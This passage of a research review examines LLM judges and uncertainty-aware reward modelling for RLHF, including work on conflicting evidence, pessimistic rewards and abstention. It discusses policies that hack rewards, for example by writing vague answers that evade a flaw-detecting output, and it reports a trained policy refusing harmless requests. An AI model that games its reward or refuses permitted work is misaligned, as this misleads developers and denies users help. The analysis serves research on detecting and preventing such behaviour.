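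The middle column suggests that the judges avoid non-committal verdicts in general. That column covers only 35 claims, but on a second dataset, which Xu built by joining contradictory sentences from Wikipedia, three of the four single judges chose a side more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. Insufficient and conflicting evidence still need different remedies, because searching for more evidence could help when there is too little, but when the evidence conflicts the judge already has both sides.

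These figures depend on labels that nobody has independently confirmed. Xu began a check in which two reviewers examined 20 claims. One reviewer thought three claims should keep a "conflicting" verdict, and the other chose two different ones. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence. For example, "refuted" is a defensible answer to an unqualified claim that masks cause hypoxia. The rates also vary with the service that runs the model. When run on two services, gpt-oss-120b gave the same verdict on only 78% of the claims, and its rate on conflicting evidence was 48% on one and 39% on the other.

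### Recognising a conflict without acting on it

A judge that chose a side might have overlooked the conflict in the evidence, or it might have been able to recognise the conflict and chosen a side anyway. To distinguish these cases, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without mentioning verdicts. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

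GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Xu excluded the other two judges because they often failed to report a conflict even when their own verdict had been "conflicting".

Asking the judges about conflict directs their attention to it, so this test doesn't show that they had noticed the conflict while reaching their verdicts. Another experiment comes closer to showing this. Xu had each judge list the evidence on each side, then give a verdict with its list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33 and had listed evidence for the other side on 23 of them.

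Writing the lists helped three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side 18% of the time instead of 29%, which removed 17 errors, but it also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. gpt-oss-120b went from 48% to 39% without an increase in that second kind of error. Mistral Small 4 didn't improve. Even if a developer asks a judge to write down merits and flaws before scoring a response, the score may not reflect both.

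### What votes and confidence conceal

A majority vote can remove a conflict that one judge reported. Xu examined 27 of the panel's errors for which all three votes were available. In 14, all three judges chose the same side. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third whose verdict was non-committal. A rule that returns "conflicting" whenever any judge does so cut the panel's rate of such errors from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%.

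The panel's confidence was little help in detecting these errors. It averaged 0.90 when the panel wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when the panel correctly chose a side on a one-sided claim.

Xu therefore tested whether a measure of conflict adds information beyond confidence, much as Opoku and Banahene had for tabular classifiers. A separate model split each claim into parts and marked the evidence on each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. Among the 344 verdicts in which a judge chose a side, confidence alone had an AUC of 0.69 for predicting which verdicts were on claims labelled as conflicting. Adding the marks raised the AUC to 0.78.

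This is some of the best evidence that a second signal is useful for text, although a detector of mixed evidence has an obvious advantage in predicting the label "conflicting". However, when Xu used both signals to decide when to withhold verdicts, the results were about the same as with a confidence threshold alone, and which method looked better depended on the thresholds chosen.

### Adding up supporting and refuting results

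Fact-checking verdicts don't show how much weight a model gives each piece of evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using 96,000 biological hypotheses known from experiments to be true or false. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The weight it gives each result is the change in its log-odds after seeing that result, measured in decibans.

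Igoe and colleagues compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the weights are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. For Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the slope was 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its weights were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but their weights were still too large. Qwen3's slope rose to 0.89 after training with a reward for accurate probabilities.

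They also tested how models combine evidence from opposite sides. If a supporting result and a refuting result are independent given the hypothesis, their joint weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. The joint weight from untrained Qwen3 differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans. The two experts' verdicts on the drug-interaction answer had a net weight of 4.8 decibans, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the answer is good. An error of 7.5 decibans could lower that chance to 35%.

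Training on accurate probabilities reduced the error to less than 1 deciban in the versions of Qwen3 that write out a probability. A version with a single numerical output, closer in design to an ordinary reward model, made the most accurate forecasts overall but had an error of 4.2 decibans. It also gave more weight to results that appeared early. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model combines opposing evidence consistently. (Related experiments are rarely fully independent, so part of the discrepancy may be legitimate.)

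Because the model reports only a probability, the test can't distinguish a hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides from one with no evidence. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary belief is richer than a single probability. The record of weights does preserve the difference. Weights of +10 and −10 decibans leave the probability unchanged, but the record shows that two strong results cancelled out.

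### From checking claims to scoring responses

A judge that scores responses has a different task. Arguments for and against a factual claim support incompatible conclusions, whereas the physician and the pharmacist can both be right about the medical answer. The fact-checking judges also received the evidence on both sides, but a judge scoring the medical answer would have to notice the missing warning itself. A judge used as a reward model normally has to give every response a number, so it can answer "conflicting" only if the developer has decided what reward to assign that verdict. Xu's error rates therefore don't predict how often such a judge would overlook a serious flaw.

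The practical lessons about using a judge carry over better. A developer who wants to know about conflicts should save the judge's lists of merits and flaws, because the final score may not reflect them. With several judges, the developer should save the individual verdicts as well as the average. Looking at the probabilities of the possible verdict words won't always help. Xu tried this with gpt-oss-120b, which writes its reasoning first and had already settled on a verdict by the end of it. In all 279 responses, the verdict it gave had a probability above 0.9999, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely words in the 57 cases where it had wrongly chosen a side.

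The test of adding up evidence needs more adaptation, because merits and flaws in a response shouldn't always add. A dangerous omission may outweigh any amount of good writing, but a friendly tone shouldn't make the omission count for less. A developer could write four versions of the medical answer, with and without the drug warning and with and without a friendly opening, and ask a judge to list the flaws in each version and score it. If the judge always lists the missing warning but takes off fewer points for it when the opening is friendly, it is detecting the flaw but giving it too little weight in the score. Applying a fixed rule to the judge's lists might then make a better reward.

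## What a second number changes when the policy is trained

A rule that turns lists of merits and flaws into a reward still produces a single number. The best reason to leave reward models as they are is a simple argument that reducing the lists to one number loses nothing.

### Why the average is enough

Suppose a reward model is unsure how good a response y is, and gives it a range of possible rewards with an average of μ(y). If the policy writes y with probability π(y), its expected reward is

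the sum over responses of π(y) × [average of r(y)] = the sum over responses of π(y) × μ(y)

The rest of the standard objective is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which depends only on the two models' probabilities. The uncertain reward therefore affects the objective only through its average, and its spread has no effect. In the exact solution, the starting model's probability for each response is multiplied by e^(μ/β), where μ is the average reward and β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 1, a response with a reward that is certain to be 1 gets a multiplier of about 2.7, and so does a response with an even chance of 3 or −1.

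The same is true of support and opposition, because subtracting the two scores and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each score and then subtracting. Training the policy therefore doesn't require a second output, though one may still help the reward model learn, as the extra heads did for Wen and colleagues.

The argument assumes that the developer wants only the highest average reward, and that the only decision is which response to write, so nobody can ask an expert, repair an answer or decline to give one. If both assumptions hold, a second number can't change the ideal policy, although it might make a practical training algorithm more stable.

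### Lowering uncertain rewards

Reward hacking is a good reason to doubt the first assumption, because the reward model's average is least reliable for the high-scoring responses that training favors.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward by imagining an adversary. The reward model gives a distribution p over a response's possible rewards. The adversary may replace it with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the divergence between the two. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

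minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by e^(−r/β) and rescales. Putting this Q back into the formula cancels the average of r and leaves

pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

With β at 1, a guaranteed reward of 1 keeps its value of 1, but the value of an even chance of 3 or −1 falls from 1 to about −0.33. The adversary raises the probability of −1 from 50% to 98%, which lowers the average reward to −0.93. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.60 for making that change gives −0.33.

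Earlier researchers who trained several reward models combined their scores in one of three ways. They took the average, took the lowest score, or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from this formula. As β grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive and the result approaches the average. As β shrinks to zero, the result approaches the lowest possible reward. In between, the formula expands into a series that starts with

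μ − σ²/(2β)

where σ² is the variance. The later terms vanish if the rewards follow a normal distribution, so the variance penalty is then exact. For other distributions it can go badly wrong, as it does for the even chance of 3 or −1:

| β | Pessimistic reward | Variance penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | −3 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −19 |

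The last two penalised rewards are lower than the reward for any possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the drift penalty, which leaves the developer one fewer setting to choose, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether uncertainty should count against a response. If a developer averages the multiplier e^(r/β) over the possible rewards instead of averaging the rewards themselves, the signs in the formula flip and the gamble is worth 2.33. Hahami and colleagues derive this optimistic version from Bayesian inference but recommend the pessimistic one to prevent reward hacking.

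Either way, the policy still receives one number. Computing that number takes more than the average reward, so a second output is useful here, but it has to describe how far the reward could be from its average. Pessimism therefore penalises conflict only when the conflict appears as spread in the possible rewards. The drug-interaction answer, on which the fifty pharmacists agreed, keeps its reward of 0.2. If the vague answer could turn out to be worth either 1.2 or −0.8, its reward falls from 0.2 to −0.23 at a β of 1.

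The spread is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in a variance estimated from five reward models at about 71% of its value. Models trained on the same comparisons can also make the same mistake, and then their scores agree and the penalty disappears.

### Two tests of cautious training

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained PURM, a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response (*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*). They measured a response's uncertainty as the average overlap, from 0 to 1, between its reward distribution and those of other responses. The policy's reward was the mean minus 10 times this overlap.

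They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against PURM and several alternatives. GPT-4o mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Best win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 14.6% | not applicable |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry score | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five reward models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 50.3% | 896 |
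| Average minus half the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

All the cautious rewards delayed the peak in win rate, but only PURM's raised it by much. Averaging five models delayed the peak as long as the two pessimistic rules did, so the delay doesn't depend on penalising uncertainty. The win rates are each policy's best at any point in training, and a developer needs a trustworthy outside judge to know when to stop training.

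PURM's advantage may not come from caution either. If two responses both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when the means are 4 points apart. The penalty for a response that scores 4 points above all the others therefore falls from 10 to 1.4, even though its standard deviation is the same. In effect, the penalty rewards responses for standing out. Sun and colleagues found that subtracting the standard deviation itself and drawing the reward at random from the predicted distribution both worked less well. A fairer test of the second output would keep the overlap penalty but give every response the same standard deviation.

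Like PRISM's standard deviations, the single measure does not separate conflict from ignorance. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell. It was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) keep the reward unchanged but multiply the drift penalty by the variance of each response's reward, so an uncertain score moves the policy less, whether the score is high or low. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary one in each of seven set-ups.

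The average reward was statistically the same in all seven, but the results varied less from run to run. With GPT-2 as the policy and the variance estimated from ten small reward models, 29% of the ordinary policies ended up no better than the starting model, compared with 5% of the cautious ones. With Mistral-7B, this happened to 36% of the ordinary policies and 7% of the cautious ones when one language model was the judge, and to 48% and 41% when another was.

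More uniform results are useful if a developer can afford only one training run. But a stronger drift penalty would also make results more uniform, and the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation. In six of the set-ups, a language model gave each response a range of scores between 1 and 100. A range 30 points wide has a variance of 75, so the algorithm as printed penalises drift 75 times as heavily for that response as the ordinary method does. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scale to between 1 and 10, the advantage shrank. They attributed this to the variances being more alike, but the variances were also smaller, which reduced the extra penalty. A better comparison would be with an ordinary policy trained with the same average penalty.

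### Reweighting responses within a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

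One unreliable score can distort the advantages of all the answers in a group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8. A long answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, but that score is unreliable. The group's average is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

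Their method, UARM, has the reward model predict an interval for each reward and treats its width as noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate how much the responses really differ, which they call the signal variance. The new advantage is

[signal variance / (signal variance + the response's noise variance)] × (r − group average) / √(signal variance)

If the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each, the average noise variance is about 26. The group's variance is about 44, so the signal variance is about 18. The padded answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40. The good answer's advantage gets slightly worse, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still compares it with an average that the padded answer inflated. Applying the same weights to the average would lower it from 9 to about 6.1 and make the good answer's advantage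 positive. If the padded answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise variance would exceed the group's variance, and all four advantages would shrink to almost zero.

Nobody has yet shown that UARM improves a policy. Pan and colleagues mention less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but their experiments test only the reward model, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. They ranked responses by uncertainty and checked the model's predictions on the half with the lowest uncertainty. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, the model explained 54.3% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. It also learned from numerical ratings, which are scarcer than comparisons between responses.

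### When the developer can do something else

A second number is more clearly useful if we drop the other assumption and let the developer respond in different ways. Suppose an expert's opinion costs 0.1, and a safe fallback, such as telling the patient to see a pharmacist, is worth 0. The vague answer is equally likely to be worth 1.2 or −0.8, so using it without asking the expert gives 0.2 on average. If the expert first reveals what the answer is worth, the developer can use it when it is worth 1.2 and use the fallback when it is worth −0.8. This gives 0.6 on average, or 0.5 after paying the expert.

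The same opinion only wastes 0.1 on the drug-interaction answer, because that answer's value is already known to be 0.2. But adding the missing warning raises its net score to 0.8, while the vague answer has no identified flaw to repair. The net score of 0.2 therefore doesn't show what a repair or an opinion could gain. Opposition puts an upper limit on the gain from a repair, and the spread of possible rewards shows what asking for an opinion could gain.

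Other remedies also work differently on the two answers:

| Remedy | Vague answer | Drug-interaction answer |
|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Could narrow the range of possible rewards | Would repeat what raters already agree on |
| A stronger judge | Might know the subject | Helps only if the first judge missed or misweighed the flaw |
| A clarifying question | Helps if the user knows the missing fact | Helps if the flaw matters only to some users |
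| Abstention | Sensible if nobody can find out more | Throws away sound advice |
| A hard limit on flaws | Changes nothing, as opposition is 0 | Stops extra merits from outweighing the omission |

The hard limit needs no change to the training algorithm. A developer could use the net score as the reward when opposition is below 0.5 and give a reward of −1 otherwise. The friendlier opening that raised the drug-interaction answer's net score from 0.2 to 0.5 would then not increase the reward until the policy also added the warning. This limit applies to every response, unlike the one in Safe RLHF.

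### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested one of these remedies in policy training. They trained a fast model to compare two responses and measured how far each pair lay from the model's training data. If the distance passed a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before giving a verdict.

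They deliberately ignored the other kind of uncertainty, where the fast model predicts that raters would be split, because they consider that split inherent in people's preferences and think a stronger judge may add little. This matches the argument about conflict and ignorance, but they didn't test it. A test would have required also sending the judge some familiar but evenly balanced pairs.

They did test whether sending pairs chosen by distance works better than sending about the same number chosen at random. In the table, the first two rows give accuracy on comparisons, and the last gives the trained policy's win rate.

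| Test | Share sent to the judge | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Arena-Hard, after training | about 18% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 29.8% |

Knowing where the fast model lacks evidence is clearly helpful on the two benchmarks, but the gain in the trained policy is much less certain. When the researchers sent only a random 6% or so of pairs to the judge, the policy's win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no judge. Using a better judge is unlikely to have lowered the win rate, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

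The method also works without a zero point, because its underlying algorithm needs only a response's average lead over the others in its group, which comparisons supply directly. But the judge only assesses how two answers compare, so if both omit the drug warning, training still pushes the policy towards the better-written one.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* gives a reason to require a random baseline in any such experiment. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a strategy for choosing which pairs of responses to label while training policies of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. The strategy first picked prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score calculated from the policy's probabilities. It brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, with judges ranging from a small classifier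 to GPT-5, and made each round of training about 20 times slower.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Xu and colleagues gave the hard cases to a better judge, while Oh and colleagues used the same judge for every pair. The second strategy also selected pairs with a large gap, on which the implicit reward is decisive, rather than pairs that revealed ignorance or conflict in a reward model. It did help in one fragile case. Training Gemma-2B to be harmless on random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with huge differences between runs, while training it on selected pairs didn't lower its accuracy.

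### Asking the user or declining to answer

A chatbot can also gather evidence by asking the user questions. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that does this with belief functions, while answering rather than in training. It builds a network of possible diagnoses and symptoms from medical textbooks, then picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty. The first questions are chosen to reduce ignorance, which is belief assigned to groups of diagnoses but not to any single one. Once little ignorance is left, questions are chosen to reduce the competition between the remaining diagnoses. If no diagnosis becomes probable enough within a set number of questions, the system abstains.

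The expert example would suggest this order, and the system beat strong baselines on medical and legal exam problems while asking fewer questions. But it combines evidence with Yager's rule, which made the drug-interaction answer look almost as unknown as the vague one. A system that judged responses with this rule could keep asking about a flaw the pharmacist had already found.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses belief masses during training. It deals with systems that look up documents before answering, where the documents may contradict the model's memory. One set of outputs estimates the evidence from memory, and another estimates the evidence with the documents included. The method uses Dempster-Shafer theory to score the conflict between the two estimates, and this score adjusts how training treats each example.

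The training examples fall into four groups, based on whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it. The researchers test what the model knows by sampling several responses without documents and checking how many are right. GPT-4o judges whether the documents contain the answer.

| Model knows the answer | Documents contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
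| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | Errors taken from the documents, and "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | Wrong answers, and "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the correct one |

In the last row, correct answers are rejected so that lucky guesses earn nothing. In the two middle rows, memory and documents may well disagree, but the policy should still answer, using whichever source is right. It should abstain only when neither has the answer. So even here, conflict and ignorance call for different behaviour, and it would be a mistake to have the policy abstain whenever the conflict score is high.

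Shin and colleagues report a better balance between answering and abstaining than earlier methods achieved. But some of that improvement must come from the grouping, which an earlier method called Divide-Then-Align already used. The conflict they study is also between two sources about one fact, as with Zadeh's two doctors, not between a response's merits and its flaws.

### When "I don't know" pays

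The simplest way to encourage abstention is to give it a fixed reward between the rewards for wrong and right answers. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, show how this goes wrong under GRPO. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an uncertain one 0.8. In a group with five right answers, one wrong and two uncertain, the average is 0.825, so training pushes the uncertain answers down. In a group with one right, four wrong and three uncertain, the average is 0.425. Before GRPO rescales these differences, the three uncertain answers exceed the average by a total of 1.125 and the right answer exceeds it by 0.575, so training mostly teaches the policy to say that it is unsure.

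Zeng and colleagues call this a bias, but the fixed reward asks for much of it. An uncertain answer falls below the group's average exactly when

right / (right + wrong) > reward for being uncertain

In the first group, definite answers were right five times out of six. Answering that question earns 0.83 on average and abstaining earns 0.8, so a policy that maximises its average reward should answer. The same policy should always abstain on questions it nearly always gets wrong. This harms later training, because a policy that always abstains on a question produces no right answers to learn from.

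The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, which initially got about 19% of their mathematics questions right. With a fixed reward of 0.5 or more, it learned to express uncertainty on nearly every training question. The table gives its results on test questions. Precision is the share of definite answers that were right, and the F1 score falls with wrong answers and needless abstention.

| Reward for uncertainty | Maths precision | Maths F1 | General precision | General F1 |
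|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 20.1 | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| 0.2 | 18.0% | 13.3 | 51.0% | 51.0 |
| 0.5 | 24.9% | 9.0 | 56.6% | 45.3 |
| 0.8 | 22.1% | 4.3 | 55.7% | 44.7 |
| UCPO | 28.5% | 22.7 | 58.6% | 43.1 |

A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, had the opposite problem in mathematics. It was right so often that it hardly ever learned to express doubt.

UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and gives uncertain answers a fraction of the right answers' advantage. The fraction grows with the share of wrong answers and shrinks as uncertain answers become more common. In the group with one right answer, the fraction is 0.28, so the three uncertain answers together get 85% as much weight as the right one, instead of nearly twice as much. In the group with five right answers, the fraction is 0.04, so training no longer makes uncertain answers less likely.

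This removed the collapse in mathematics, but on general questions the Llama model expressed uncertainty 47% of the time, and its F1 was still lower than with no reward for uncertainty. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the developer has to decide.

Penalties for uncertainty can have a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues raised PURM's penalty weight from 10 to 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. A reward model may be as uncertain about a correct answer on a rare disease as it is about an exploit, and the penalty lowers the reward for both. But a policy trained without the penalty can also be over-cautious. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the policy trained on the ordinary score refused harmless requests that the PURM-trained policy answered.

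### Exploiting the second output

A policy can learn to exploit any number that affects its reward. Suppose a developer weights flaws three times as heavily as merits. The drug-interaction answer then gets 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, while the vague answer still gets 0.2. Adding the warning would be the best improvement, but being vague is easier because an answer that makes few claims gives the opposition output little to detect.

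Routing uncertain pairs to a strong judge reduces what the policy can gain from exploiting the fast model's errors on those pairs. The policy can still gain from responses that the fast model scores too highly with low uncertainty, because these never reach the judge. A weak judge's approval is also poor evidence that the policy has improved. With a small classifier as the judge, some of Oh and colleagues' policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting models but lost over 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks.

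A developer could look for this kind of exploitation by repeating the experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, but with two outputs. The developer would train one reward model on the first half of the ratings and another on the second, with each model scoring support and opposition separately. If a policy trained against the first model lowers that model's opposition score but not the second's, it has learned to write answers whose flaws the first model misses. If both scores fall, people would still need to check a sample of the answers, because both models might miss the same omissions.
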